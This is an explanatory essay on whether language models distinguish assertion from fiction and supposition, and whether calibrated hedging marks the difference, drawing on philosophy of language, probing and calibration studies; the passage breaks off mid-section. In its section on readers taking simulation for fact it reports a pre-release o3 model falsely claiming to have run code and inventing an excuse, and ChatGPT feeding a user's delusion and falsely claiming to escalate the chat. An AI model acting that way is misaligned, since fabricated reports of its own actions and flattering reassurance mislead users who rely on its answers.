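# Simulation and assertion in language models, and whether calibrated uncertainty can mark the difference

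## What it is to assert, suppose or pretend

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, how a text is likely to go on. People ask these programs to state facts, write stories, play characters and reason from hypotheses. In all of these uses, much of the output is plain declarative sentences, and a line in a story can match a factual answer word for word. It is an open question whether a model distinguishes the two, either in its wording or in its internal states. One possible mark of the difference is calibrated confidence, meaning a probability that matches how often the predicted thing turns out to be true. Philosophers worked on the human version of this problem long before language models existed, and most of the useful vocabulary comes from them.

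A physics teacher says "Opposite magnetic poles attract each other" when a pupil asks what magnets do. A novelist gives the same sentence to the narrator of a story. A student writes "Suppose that opposite magnetic poles attract each other" and works out which way a compass needle should turn. A boy reads the sentence aloud from a worksheet because it is his turn. The sentence has the same meaning and is true in every case, but only the teacher asserts it.

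### Content and force

Philosophers distinguish a sentence's content, which is what it says and can be true or false, from its force, which is what a speaker does with that content. She may assert it, suppose it, ask whether it holds, or say it in pretence. In *Begriffsschrift* (1879), the German logician Gottlob Frege used the magnet sentence to introduce a notation that keeps the two apart. He wrote a horizontal line, the content stroke, in front of a content, and added a vertical line at its left end, the judgement stroke, to affirm it. A writer who uses both strokes (⊢ A) acknowledges A as true, while one who uses only the horizontal stroke (— A) just puts the idea before the reader, for instance to draw consequences from it and check whether they hold, as the student with the compass needle does.

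Frege treated negation as part of a sentence's content. Someone who begins an indirect proof with "Suppose that the line segments AB and CD are not equal" has asserted nothing, even though the content includes a "not". So treating a sentence as false is different from not asserting it. A model could in principle represent "Sherlock Holmes shares rooms with Dr Watson" as false of the real London without representing it as part of a story.

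Peter Geach (1965), in *Assertion*, named this separation "the Frege point" and showed how much ordinary reasoning depends on it. In the argument "If opposite poles attract, the needle will turn; opposite poles attract; so the needle will turn", the speaker asserts "opposite poles attract" in the second step but not in the "if" clause, yet the argument is valid only because the content is the same in both places. Gilbert Ryle had objected that an unstated statement is a contradiction in terms. Geach replied that the paradox comes from the word "statement" and disappears if we speak of propositions, which a person can put forward for consideration without asserting them.

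Ordinary language has no equivalent of the judgement stroke. Geach pointed out that even "It is true that" can go inside an "if" clause, where it asserts nothing. In print, readers may presume that a sentence standing by itself in a work of nonfiction is an assertion, but they must already know that the work is nonfiction. Donald Davidson argued more generally, as Pagin and Marsili explain in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion*, that liars, jokers and actors could use any conventional sign of assertion without the force it was supposed to guarantee. Likewise, if developers trained a language model to put a special sign before its assertions, the model could also write a character who uses the sign. A signal outside the text, such as a measurement of the model's internal state, would escape at least this form of the argument.

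### Pretending without deceiving

Fiction is harder to explain than supposition because a novelist writes declarative sentences without putting "suppose" in front of them. Searle (1975), in *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse*, compared a New York Times report by Eileen Shanahan with the opening of an Iris Murdoch novel, in which a second lieutenant potters about a garden outside Dublin. Both writers use their words almost entirely literally, but Shanahan is making an assertion, and Searle held that she must therefore follow four rules. She commits herself to the truth of what she writes, she must be able to give evidence or reasons for it, it must not already be obvious to her and her readers, and she commits herself to believing it. Depending on which rule she breaks, readers can call her report false, unfounded or pointless, or call her a liar. These criticisms don't apply to Murdoch,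 who has made no mistake if no such lieutenant ever lived.

On Searle's account, Murdoch is pretending to make assertions the way a charades player pretends to be Nixon. She acts as if she were asserting but doesn't intend to deceive anyone. Shared conventions suspend the usual commitments of assertion without changing what the words mean. Searle concluded that the author's intention makes a text fiction, not any grammatical or semantic property of the text.

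Some philosophers say that storytelling is a speech act in its own right. Searle objected that the meaning of a sentence determines which act a speaker performs with it, so if storytelling were a separate act, readers of fiction would have to learn every word again. The objection seems weak, since the same sentence can already be asserted, supposed or read aloud without changing its meaning. On either view, the novelist is not asserting. Searle's claim about the text concerns what makes it fiction, and is compatible with the text containing plenty of evidence that it is fiction, from "Once upon a time" to a narrator who reports other people's thoughts. A program that learns from text has only this kind of evidence to go on.

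The frame, meaning the setting that fixes how to take the sentences, does not apply to every sentence inside it. Searle tests what an author is committed to by asking what would count as a mistake. If Holmes and Watson take a geographically impossible route from Baker Street to Paddington, Conan Doyle has made a mistake, even though Watson's non-existence is not one. Searle considers Tolstoy's remark about happy and unhappy families at the start of *Anna Karenina* a genuine assertion. A critic who writes that Watson married and Holmes did not is making an assertion about the stories, which anyone can check against the books.

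### What assertion asks of a speaker

G. E. Moore noticed that "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true and is still absurd to assert. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) built a test for language models on this observation in *Assertion and Belief*, and one of their cases shows how the absurdity depends on force. A pupil, told to read a worksheet aloud and add a comment, says "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." This is not absurd, because reading a line aloud does not present the reader as believing it. Adding "but I don't believe that" to the magnet sentence would likewise be absurd for the teacher but not in the other three uses. The boy with the worksheet may add it, the student may suppose both halves together, and the novelist's disbelief is no fault in her story.

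Moore's explanation was that a speaker who asserts something implies that she believes it. Belief accounts of assertion build on this. Since liars also make assertions, the speaker need not actually believe what she says, and these accounts usually require only that she represent herself as believing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that "represents" is hard to define here, because an actor on stage also represents himself, in one sense, as believing his lines, though he does not invite the audience to think that he does.

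Timothy Williamson proposed the stronger requirement that one must assert something only if one knows it. This rule is supported by how odd it is to tell a friend flatly that her lottery ticket lost when one knows only the odds, however long they are. But a person who reads 4.35 off a clock that stopped days ago, when it happens to be 4.35, seems to answer properly without knowing the time. Jennifer Lackey's case of a creationist teacher is harder still for both accounts. The teacher tells her class that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus* because she recognises that the evidence supports it, though she does not believe it. Many consider her assertion proper, which suggests that what a speaker needs is good grounds. Early experiments on ordinary speakers seemed to favour the knowledge rule, but later ones, which used questions about what a speaker is permitted to say, mostly favoured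 justification.

Commitment accounts instead explain assertion by its consequences. C. S. Peirce held that an asserter makes herself liable to penalties if the content is false and she has no sufficient excuse. For Robert Brandom, she takes on a duty to defend the claim against legitimate challenges and authorises her hearers to claim whatever follows from it. Others add that she must withdraw the claim if she cannot defend it. These responsibilities distinguish asserting from guessing, which also presents a content as true in some sense. To assert, then, is to present a content as true and take responsibility for it. This definition assumes little about the speaker's mind, which is convenient when the speaker may be a program, but it leaves open whether a program can take responsibility for anything.

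### How a language model produces a sentence

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, often by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability the model gives to a whole passage is the product of these steps:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

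After "Opposite magnetic poles", a well-trained model will give "attract" a high probability. If the same words follow three pages of a fantasy in which magnets work backwards, it may give "repel" a higher probability than "attract", and that would be a good prediction too. The probabilities measure how well a continuation fits the text before it, not whether it is true. Next-token prediction yields so many correct answers because in much factual writing the fitting continuation is also the true one.

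Developers train a base model only by running it over a very large collection of text and adjusting its parameters to make the token that actually came next more probable. This procedure contains nothing like a judgement stroke, since it rewards a correct guess about Murdoch's next word exactly as it rewards one about Shanahan's. But training still favours sensitivity to frames, because news reports and novels continue differently and a model that picks up on the kind of text will predict better. Experiments have to show whether that sensitivity amounts to representing a story as a story or only to catching its style.

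Developers turn a base model into an assistant through post-training, typically on example dialogues and on human ratings of its answers. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, discuss a suggestion by the philosophers Butlin and Viebahn that a base model's output may have no function beyond being statistically probable, whereas suitable further training may give a model the function of producing sentences that are true or informative. If Butlin and Viebahn are right, the distinction between asserting something and merely continuing a text could first apply after post-training.

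The assistant remains one character among those the model can write. A conversation is a text with two speakers, and post-training makes the model reliable at writing one of them. The model will also write a pirate or a crooked lawyer on request, and some philosophers hold that the assistant's lines are role-play too. Frames can also nest, as when the assistant tells a story in which a character lies. Williams and Bayne observe that people worry less about a false sentence when the user has asked for a short piece of fiction.

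### Looking inside the model

As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. An experimenter can feed in thousands of short statements, some true ("Paris is in France") and some false ("Paris is in Peru"), save the activations from one layer, and fit a linear probe to them. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "true" if the total passes a threshold. If the probe also correctly sorts statements that were not used to fit it, then true and false statements separate along a direction in the space of activations. Marks and Tegmark (2024), whose work Williams and Bayne describe, found such truth directions in two models of the LLaMA family. A successful probe shows only that the activations contain information that distinguishes the two groups of statements,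 and it may be detecting something that merely accompanies truth. Marks and Tegmark therefore also steered the models by adding a chosen vector to the activations and observing how behaviour changed. Shifting the activations along the truth direction made the models treat false statements as true, and shifting them the other way made the models treat true statements as false. This is much better evidence that the models use the information the probe finds.

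A truth direction concerns a sentence's content, however, so it doesn't settle how a model represents a true sentence spoken by a liar in a novel. Williams and Bayne also cite a result that bears more on what a model is doing with its text. Todd and colleagues (2023) found internal states that represent tasks, such as translating from English to Spanish or giving the antonym of a word. By intervening on these states, they could start or interrupt the task across a wide range of texts. So for simple tasks, at least, a model can represent the task separately from its subject matter. It does not follow that a model represents "telling a story" in this way.

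### Two questions to keep apart

Whether a sentence is likely to be true is a separate question from whether the speaker is putting it forward as true. In its four uses, the magnet sentence is equally likely to be true, but it is not always put forward as true. Claims put forward as true can also differ in whether they are true. Someone who trusts a slow clock asserts a falsehood in the same way that someone with a good clock asserts a truth.

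Uncertain assertions are easy to confuse with suppositions because "probably" and "suppose" both seem to weaken the speaker's commitment to a claim, but "probably" only lowers that commitment, while "suppose" removes it. A forecaster who says "It will probably rain tomorrow" is still accountable for her claim, and she is a bad forecaster if nine in ten of the days she says this about stay dry. A novelist who writes the same sentence in a story isn't making a forecast, whatever the weather turns out to be.

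## Whether everything a model says carries the same declarative weight

A common complaint about language models is that everything they write sounds equally certain. A well-known date, a guess and an invention can all appear as flat declarative sentences, and the reader has to check elsewhere to tell them apart. The strong version of the complaint is that the output contains no words that show how certain a claim is. A weaker version is that it contains such words, but they don't track the model's confidence, so "probably" reflects the model's style and doesn't help the reader judge the claim.

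The claim that everything a model says carries the same declarative weight is false if taken literally. An assistant asked for a bedtime story will usually give it a title and a conventional opening, and assistants sometimes write "I'm not sure" when answering. The title marks the text as a story, while the hedge only weakens a claim. Most of the available measurements concern hedges in answers to factual questions.

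### Scoring a sentence against the model's confidence

Testing the weak form requires measuring how certain each assertion sounds and how confident the model is in it. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) proposes a way to measure both. It defines an assertion's decisiveness as the probability a reader would assign to it based only on the response. A second language model plays the reader, and its scores can come close to those people give in surveys. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026), the judging model gave sentences containing "probably" an average score of 0.68, compared with a human median of 0.70, and sentences containing "unlikely" an average of 0.20, the same as the human median.

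The other number is the model's intrinsic confidence, which the experimenters get by asking the same question 20 more times. It is the share of the new answers that do not contradict the original assertion, so five contradictions in 20 make it 0.75. Faithful calibration is agreement between decisiveness and intrinsic confidence, and a response with N assertions scores

faithfulness = 1 − (1/N) × Σ |decisiveness(Aₙ) − confidence(Aₙ)|

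Say a user asks about an obscure bridge and gets three sentences back. The numbers here are invented for illustration.

| Sentence | Decisiveness | Intrinsic confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge is in Norway. | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| It opened in 1931. | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| A local engineer probably designed it. | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

The gaps average 0.3, so the response scores 0.7. It loses points because it states a date without hedging, though the model mostly fails to repeat that date, and because it includes an unnecessary "probably". The score doesn't depend on whether the bridge really opened in 1931, so a model that gives the same wrong date every time is perfectly faithful when it states that date without hedging.

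The score is also valid only if the sentences are assertions. If the user had asked for a short story about a bridge, each new sample might give the bridge a different country and opening date. Intrinsic confidence would then be close to zero while the narrator sounded quite sure, so the story would get a very low score even though nothing was wrong with it.

A plain average over many answers would favour models that are usually confident. One that always sounds certain, and has a confidence of 0.9 in everything, would score 0.9 without ever adjusting its wording. So Yona and colleagues sort the answers into ten bins by confidence, average the scores within each bin, and give every bin equal weight. They call the result conditional mean faithful generation, or cMFG. If a model always sounds certain, its score on an answer simply equals its confidence v in that answer, and the average over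 all levels of confidence is

∫₀¹ v dv = 0.5

This is why researchers treat 0.5 as the score of a model whose wording tells the reader nothing.

A score above the 0.5 baseline does not by itself show that a model's hedges follow its confidence, so one also has to check whether decisiveness rises and falls with confidence. Yona and colleagues write that answering at a random level of decisiveness also gives 0.5. That holds for a model that flips a coin between a decisiveness of 1 and a decisiveness of 0, but one that draws its decisiveness evenly from the whole range would score about 0.67. A model that put the same hedge on every answer, with a decisiveness of 0.5, would have an average gap of 0.25 and score 0.75, although its hedges would carry no information either.

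### How models have scored

Yona and colleagues tested three of Google's Gemini models and two of OpenAI's GPT models on real search queries and on a harder set of questions that includes many obscure people and works. When simply told to answer in one sentence, all five scored between 0.52 and 0.57. They expressed no uncertainty, although even the most confident model averaged only about 0.8 in confidence on the harder set. The strong form of the complaint was therefore about right for short factual answers from these models. Part of the reason may be grading that rewards guessing over admitting ignorance.

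The models did somewhat better when instructed to hedge if uncertain. Gemini Ultra reached 0.70 on the harder questions, the best result in the study but still below the score for giving every answer the same moderate hedge. Its score fell to 0.53 when the experimenters added worked examples. Decisiveness and confidence correlated only weakly, which means that the models often hedged answers they would have given again and flatly stated answers they would not have.

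*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, found much the same across 16 models and ten sets of questions. Average cMFG ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 with a plain prompt and from 0.50 to 0.62 with hedging prompts. The second range is generous because it uses whichever hedging prompt worked best for each model on each set. The study also correlated average decisiveness with average confidence across the question sets. For 14 of the 16 models the correlation lay between −0.22 and 0.23, so these models hardly sounded less sure on the sets where they were less sure. One of the two exceptions was the base model Llama 3.1 8B, which had a correlation of 0.65 but an unremarkable cMFG, so a model can do well on one measure of faithfulness without doing well on the other.

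cMFG has another fault, which *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) describes. Some models never have low confidence in anything, which leaves some of the ten bins empty, and the usual practice is to fill an empty bin with 0.5. A model whose confidence always lies between 0.6 and 1.0, and whose wording matches it perfectly, would then score 0.7. The proposed replacement, cMFG*, averages only over the range of confidence that the model actually uses. This is fairer to that model but moves the baseline, since a model with the same range that always sounded certain would now score about 0.8. Scores on the two scales are not comparable, and 0.5 has no special meaning on the new one.

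Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, used cMFG* to compare reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, with ordinary models built on the same base. They found that reasoning training did not, on its own, improve the match between wording and confidence. The written working might make doubts visible, and Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, cite two studies in which reasoning models did express their confidence better.

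Their results also raise doubt about what the wording should match. They estimated confidence in three ways. For the reasoning model QwQ-32B on a set of expert-level questions, average confidence was 0.82 by a method that uses the model's activations, 0.61 by token probabilities and 0.70 by resampling. The model's average decisiveness was 0.55, and it got 11 per cent of the questions right. Its wording was therefore less confident than all three estimates, but far more confident than its accuracy warranted. The three estimates also differ by as much as 0.21, so "the model's own confidence" may not be a single quantity that a hedge could express.

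This kind of working often includes steps such as "Suppose that n is even". A low decisiveness score for such a step would be misleading, because the step is a supposition, not an uncertain claim about n.

### Reading hedges on the model's own terms

All of these scores are based on what a model's hedges would mean to a person, which could underrate the model. It might write "perhaps" whenever its confidence is around 0.9, which would mislead a newcomer, but a reader who had learned the habit could still rely on it. Liu and Cohan tested for such habits in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. They instructed every model to hedge according to its uncertainty. For each hedging phrase, they averaged the model's intrinsic confidence over the sentences that contained it, and they treated sentences with no hedge as one more category.

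Within a single set of questions, hedges predicted GPT-5's confidence fairly well. Estimating its confidence in a new sentence from the average for that sentence's hedge gave a typical error of 0.11. The error rose to 0.26 when the average came from a different set of questions, so a reader who learned what "likely" meant in science questions could not assume it meant the same in history questions.

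Gemini 3.1 Pro looks much steadier, with errors of 0.08 and 0.12, but its hedges all express similar levels of confidence, which makes the meaning of each one easier to predict. The standard deviation of their average confidences was only 8 per cent of the mean, against 16 per cent for GPT-5 and 29 per cent for the small Llama 3.1 model. If the mean were 0.9, for example, most of Gemini's hedges would lie within about 0.07 of it. Larger models generally showed less variety than smaller ones.

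Most of the models ranked their phrases in a fairly consistent order across subjects. For Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, the average correlation between rankings was 0.88. It dropped to 0.27 when Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, and most of the models they re-examined showed a similar drop, though the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B did not. So the weak form of the complaint is slightly overstated. When a model is told to hedge, readers can typically learn something from whether it hedges at all, but little more from whether it uses "likely" or "I think".

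Another result also suggests that a model can score higher on cMFG without signalling its uncertainty any better. Liu and colleagues had raised cMFG by telling models that they were highly aware of their own uncertainty. When Liu and Cohan gave four models a similar prompt, the average confidence levels behind different phrases moved closer together for all four. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the relative spread fell from 22 to 15 per cent. More uniform hedging would explain both the higher scores and the narrower spread, since it raises cMFG.

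Part of the trouble might be that models represent the meanings of these words poorly. Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen (2025), in *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models*, used controlled stories to test models on epistemic expressions, the words and grammatical forms with which speakers show how strong their evidence is. They found that the models' performance was limited and not robust, and concluded that models need richer representations of what such expressions mean. This can't be the whole explanation, because the judging model in Liu and Cohan's study scored common hedges almost exactly as people do. At least one model can therefore interpret these words well, yet the models in that study were still poor at choosing between them.

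### Uncertainty inside a model and none in its text

Nothing in a base model's training requires it to hedge when it is uncertain. Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) studied the possible consequences in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, using a small model they trained from scratch on Classical Chinese texts, with no post-training. They measured the model's perplexity, which is high when it assigns a text low probability, on three groups of 92 historical statements. The first group described real events, such as the general Huo Qubing marching out from Longxi. The second described invented events, such as an emperor ordering the conquest of the Arab Empire. The third added fictional details to real events. In one example, the poet Su Shi passes the imperial examination, as he did in 1057, and presents the art of flying.

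Average perplexity was 31 for the real events, 75 for the invented ones and 133 for the mixtures. The model had hardly ever seen the complete real statements in training, so it was not just recognising sentences. Chen and colleagues also followed a much smaller set, of three statements per group, through training. The ratio of perplexity on invented events to perplexity on real ones grew from 1.21 to 1.50. But phrases such as "not known" and "never heard of" appeared in roughly 2 to 8 per cent of answers to unfamiliar questions, with no upward trend.

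The model even used these phrases professing ignorance more often on familiar questions (8.3 per cent) than on unfamiliar ones (3.5 per cent). Ministers in the old texts habitually say "this foolish minister does not know" before giving a detailed answer, and the model had learned the formula. Chen and colleagues call the difference only suggestive, because it rests on successive snapshots of one training run. But it illustrates a general problem with learning to predict text, which is that a model learns when writers profess ignorance. Even if every writer were sincere, what they didn't know could differ from what the model doesn't know.

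None of the eight models that Chen and colleagues tried, including the English GPT-2 family, hedged usefully, and the perplexity gap appeared in all but the two smallest Japanese models. Their conclusion that saying "I don't know" requires explicit training seems too strong, because the models had at most 1.56 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Perplexity is also an imprecise measure here, because a true but very surprising event would raise it too. The experiment does show that a model's internal signal can grow without a change in its words.

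### When hedging becomes a style

Post-training can make a model hedge, and some assistants now hedge a great deal. Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, compared 75 argumentative essays by human experts and 75 by non-experts with 75 written by four models, among them GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. He separated epistemic markers that tie a claim to evidence or restrict its scope from "performed hesitancy", such as remarks on how complex an issue is, which sounds uncertain without saying what is uncertain. The models' essays contained performed hesitancy at twice the human density. The comparison is not quite even, since the models were prompted to engage honestly with uncertainty and the human writers were not. Bakhshi's categories also depend on the wording alone, so they can't show whether a model was in fact unsure. Still, his results are hard to square with the strong form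 of the complaint, that everything a model says carries the same declarative weight, because the models' essays were full of epistemic markers, even if many of them were only decorative.

Yona, Geva and Matias make hedging central to their proposal for dealing with hallucination. The word usually refers to false statements that a model produces, but they would reserve it for errors the model states with confidence. In their view, a model that hedges an error appropriately has only offered a hypothesis. They add that a model that hedges everything equally gives no signal about which statements are more likely to be wrong, even if its hedges match its overall error rate.

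"It was probably 1931" is less misleading than "It was 1931", but it is still an assertion, like the forecaster's "probably", so a hedged error should not be called a hypothesis.

The argument about hedging as a style has been liveliest over Claude, Anthropic's family of models. *Is Claude’s genuine uncertainty performative?*, an online essay, compares how several models answer when asked whether they think they are conscious. Claude Opus 4.5 calls the question genuinely uncertain and says "I honestly don't know", while GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro say they do not think they are. Claude also hedges this way in unrelated conversations. Anthropic may have rewarded expressions of uncertainty in training, or it may have given Claude its reasons for being uncertain, and Claude may have come to the same view by engaging with them. The essay quotes Kyle Fish of Anthropic, who said in an interview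 that Anthropic wanted Claude's answers to reflect the company's own uncertainty, and that training overwhelmingly shapes what a model says on the subject.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes the same habit in a passage that the essay quotes. Anthropic used influence functions, a technique for estimating which training examples contributed most to an output, to trace phrases like "I genuinely don't know what I am". The phrases often led back to material about Claude's character, specifically about uncertainty over whether models are conscious. Anthropic judged the model's attraction to the topic excessive and "in some cases overly performative".

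Tracing a phrase to its source does not show that it is insincere, since people also learn from others how to express doubt. But it is a good reason not to treat the phrase as a readout of the model's internal state, and the same caution applies to a flat denial if training produced it. Resampling would not help, because a model that says "I honestly don't know" 20 times out of 20 would be just as consistent whether it had a settled view or a trained response.

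### When readers take simulation for fact

Some of the worst misunderstandings arise when a model writes what a person in its position might say and the reader takes it as a report. These misunderstandings have little to do with hedging.

In April 2025 the research lab Transluce published *Investigating Truthfulness in a Pre-Release o3 Model*, about an early version of OpenAI's o3. The model had no tool for running code in these tests, yet it often claimed to have run some, in one case on a laptop outside the chat. It also gave a user a number it claimed to have tested and found to be prime. When the user objected that the number was not prime, the model attributed the error to a copying mistake. Programmers do write such things, and the lines would be unremarkable in a story about one, but this user had made a plain request and had good reason to take the answer as true.

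The model could have said that it had not run anything, or presented the output as what it expected the code to print. Hedging with "I probably ran the code" would not have helped, because the fault was not excessive confidence in a reasonable claim.

Conversations that feed a user's delusions tend to develop more slowly, and the frame can shift along the way. Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman described one in the New York Times in August 2025. Over three weeks, ChatGPT encouraged a Canadian man's belief that he had discovered a revolutionary kind of math. He asked it for a reality check more than 50 times, and it kept reassuring him. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who read parts of the transcript for the newspaper, compared chatbots to improvisers who build on the scene so far. In that comparison, telling him by then to get some sleep and talk to a friend would have spoiled the scene.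 The man finally described his discovery to Gemini, which had not been part of the earlier conversation, and it told him the discovery was almost certainly not real.

The case is especially troubling because the man asked, "Is this real?" That question ought to take a conversation out of a fiction, but on Toner's reading the model answered it as part of the story. When the man realised what had happened and complained in the same conversation, ChatGPT claimed that it was escalating the conversation to OpenAI for review. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who later analysed the transcript, reported that OpenAI had confirmed ChatGPT could not do this.

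## Whether a model can assert, and whether it recognises assertion

ChatGPT's claim that it was escalating a conversation to OpenAI was false, but it was a lie only if ChatGPT can make assertions. Philosophers disagree about whether chatbots can. If they can't, everything a chatbot writes is simulated, and there are no assertions for a signal to pick out. Experimenters can more easily test whether a model recognises assertion when it reads about people talking.

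### The case against machine assertion

Reto Gubelmann argues in *Large Language Models, Agency, and Why Speech Acts are Beyond Them (For Now)* (2024) that to use language is to act, and that language models can't act because they have no intentions. In his view only autonomous organisms have intentions, and a language model is a mechanism. Williams and Bayne illustrate the appeal of this objection with ants that happen to trace "N'djamena is the capital of Chad" in the sand. The sentence is true, but nobody has asserted it.

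Unlike the ants' tracks, a chatbot's answers are not accidents. Williams and Bayne suggest that the internal states Todd and colleagues found, which can start or interrupt a task such as translation, may play part of the role that intentions play in people. Gubelmann could reply that a state can steer a computation without being a purpose of the model's own. They would then disagree about whether an intention is anything more than a state with the right effects on behaviour, which measuring activations will not settle.

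Other objections concern what a speaker must grasp. On Paul Grice's influential account, a speaker intends her hearer to believe something, to recognise that intention, and to form the belief partly because he recognises it. Language models have reasoned unreliably about other minds in tests, so they may not form such complex intentions. But children under three probably don't either, and adults often rely on simpler shortcuts in conversation. A related worry is that a program trained on text can't understand a word like "red". Williams and Bayne answer that a blind person partly grasps "red" through what follows from calling something red, and that a model could partly grasp it in the same way.

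Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn object that a speaker can assert only if the people it talks to can sanction it for breaking the rules of assertion. Users can keep track of how reliable a chatbot is, and post-training makes some chatbots responsive to such judgements. But a sanction must also be bad for whoever receives it, and Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that current chatbots have interests that a loss of credibility could damage. They compare chatbots to a thermometer that has a feedback button and cleans and recalibrates itself after enough complaints. It would be odd to call those complaints a punishment, even though the thermometer responds to them.

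This objection fits well with Peirce's idea that an asserter makes herself liable to penalties. One way round it is to hold someone else liable. Philip Nickel proposed that machines speak on behalf of people or companies, as an eight-year-old does when her father sends her to buy flour. This may work for a police department whose software issues traffic fines, because the department endorses every fine. Williams and Bayne doubt that it works for a general-purpose chatbot. Software composes each answer without anyone's direct involvement, so it is hard to say whose assertion it would be.

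### At the edge of assertion

The case that models can assert rests largely on behaviour. Williams and Bayne argue that advanced chatbots defend, explain and withdraw their claims, much as an asserter should on commitment accounts, whereas a talking clock does none of this. Chatbots also seem to switch between stating, asking, warning and pretending, which can naturally be described as changes of force.

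Williams and Bayne conclude that chatbots are "proto-asserters". They compare them to a toddler who answers "zoo!" when a parent asks what she did today. She has some of what assertion requires, such as a limited understanding of the words and some responsiveness to correction, but she hardly cares about her reputation for accuracy. It seems arbitrary to insist that she either asserts fully or not at all. The philosophers Green and Michel hold a similar all-or-nothing view, because they find it unclear what it could mean to promise or assert to some degree. The toddler example is a good reply to them, because the abilities behind assertion plainly develop gradually, even if the word "assertion" suggests a sharp line.

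A chatbot's readiness to defend its claims is weaker evidence of assertion than it looks. When the early o3 model wrongly said a number was prime, it blamed a copying mistake, as a person answering for a claim might well do, but it had invented the excuse as well as the claim. A defence is only useful to a listener if it has some connection with how the speaker arrived at the claim.

Proto-assertion also describes a speaker's abilities, not individual sentences. Toddlers play pretend too, and when a child says she went to the zoo, her parents can't tell whether she really went or is pretending just from knowing that she is a proto-asserter.

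### Passing on knowledge without intending to

A defender of machine assertion can concede that chatbots have no beliefs or intentions but argue that this makes no difference to someone who wants to know when a shop closes. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, sets out this position in order to attack it. On this view, a chatbot's declarative sentence is at least a quasi-assertion. If a state that carries information reliably causes the sentence, a hearer can learn from the sentence just as she would from a person, whether or not that state counts as a belief. Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller give the example of an airport loudspeaker, from which passengers learn the same thing in the same way whether an employee or a computer makes the announcement.

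Almotahari replies that people pass on knowledge by cooperating. A cooperative speaker has what he calls discursive respect, a disposition to take proper account of her partner's goal in the conversation and act accordingly. He argues that someone who receives this respect in a joint undertaking and doesn't return it is taking advantage of their partner. So if chatbots had discursive respect, or any state with the same function, their users would owe it to them. But a user who closes the browser tab while a chatbot is still answering owes it nothing, whereas someone who walks away while a friend is talking owes the friend an explanation or an apology. Almotahari infers that chatbots lack discursive respect and cannot assert. They may still pass on knowledge the way a reliable clock or an animal's signal does.

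The argument moves too quickly from what users owe a chatbot to what the chatbot is disposed to do. Almotahari suggests that users owe chatbots nothing because being ignored can't harm them. But a system that can't be harmed could still be thoroughly disposed to work out what its user wants to know and to get it right. He would answer that this disposition is not the same attitude, because it lacks the moral standing that goes with respect. That reply depends heavily on his decision to reserve the word "assertion" for the way cooperative adults transmit knowledge, which means that very young children don't assert either.

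Fiction is a more serious problem for the quasi-assertion view. An airport loudspeaker only makes announcements, but a chatbot produces reports and stories with the same machinery, so a sentence can't be a quasi-assertion just because the chatbot produced it. Freiman and Miller's definition, which Williams and Bayne quote, requires the output to conform to an epistemic norm that suits the context. That seems right, but someone or something then has to tell the contexts apart.

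### The assistant as a role

In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds proposed instead that a dialogue agent plays a character, and that people can say the character believes or lies without ascribing beliefs or lies to the program. The model also keeps open a range of characters that fit the text so far, rather than settling on one at the start of a conversation.

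They illustrated this with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot says it has thought of an object, answers the player's questions and then names the object. If the player regenerates the last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits the earlier answers equally well. The chatbot had never chosen an object, so its claim to have thought of one suited the character it was playing but didn't report a real choice.

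The role-play account makes good sense of the early o3 model's claim to have a laptop outside the chat, because a programmer in the same conversation might well have had one. It is less useful for deciding whether chatbots assert. If every line is role-play, then the assistant's answer about magnets and a pirate's lie about buried treasure are both role-play. Within its role, though, the assistant character still puts some sentences forward as true and offers others as fiction, and that difference matters to the user. Playing a role also doesn't always excuse a speaker. If audience members described their symptoms to an actor playing a doctor, and he gave them advice in character that he knew they would follow, it would be a poor defence to say that he was only acting. Experiments with truth probes can test whether a model keeps track of the truth while it plays a role.

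Fintan Mallory thinks people who chat with a program are playing a game of make-believe in which the chatbot is a prop, so it need not have any of the abilities they pretend it has. Williams and Bayne compare this to pretending a cardboard box is a fire engine, which doesn't require the box to be able to fight fires. They object that chatbots would then differ from calculators only in being better props, even though chatbots have internal states that behave at least somewhat like beliefs.

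### Whether there are beliefs to express

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, looked for beliefs in behaviour alone. They started from the idea that a system has a belief if we can predict its actions by assuming that it is rational and has that belief. If a model is 40 per cent sure that a patient has kidney disease, the probability it states, its decision about ordering a test and its willingness to bet should all fit that number.

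Nine models were given 500 cases in each of three fields. They judged whether patients should be tested for kidney disease, read transcripts of the party game Werewolf to work out who the werewolf was, and predicted the results of social science experiments. They answered 16 questions about each case, three about probability and thirteen that called for a decision. Some of the decisions were the same problem in different words. For example, a rule to act if the probability is above one third, a warning that a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm, and a bet that wins two points or loses one all have the same break-even point.

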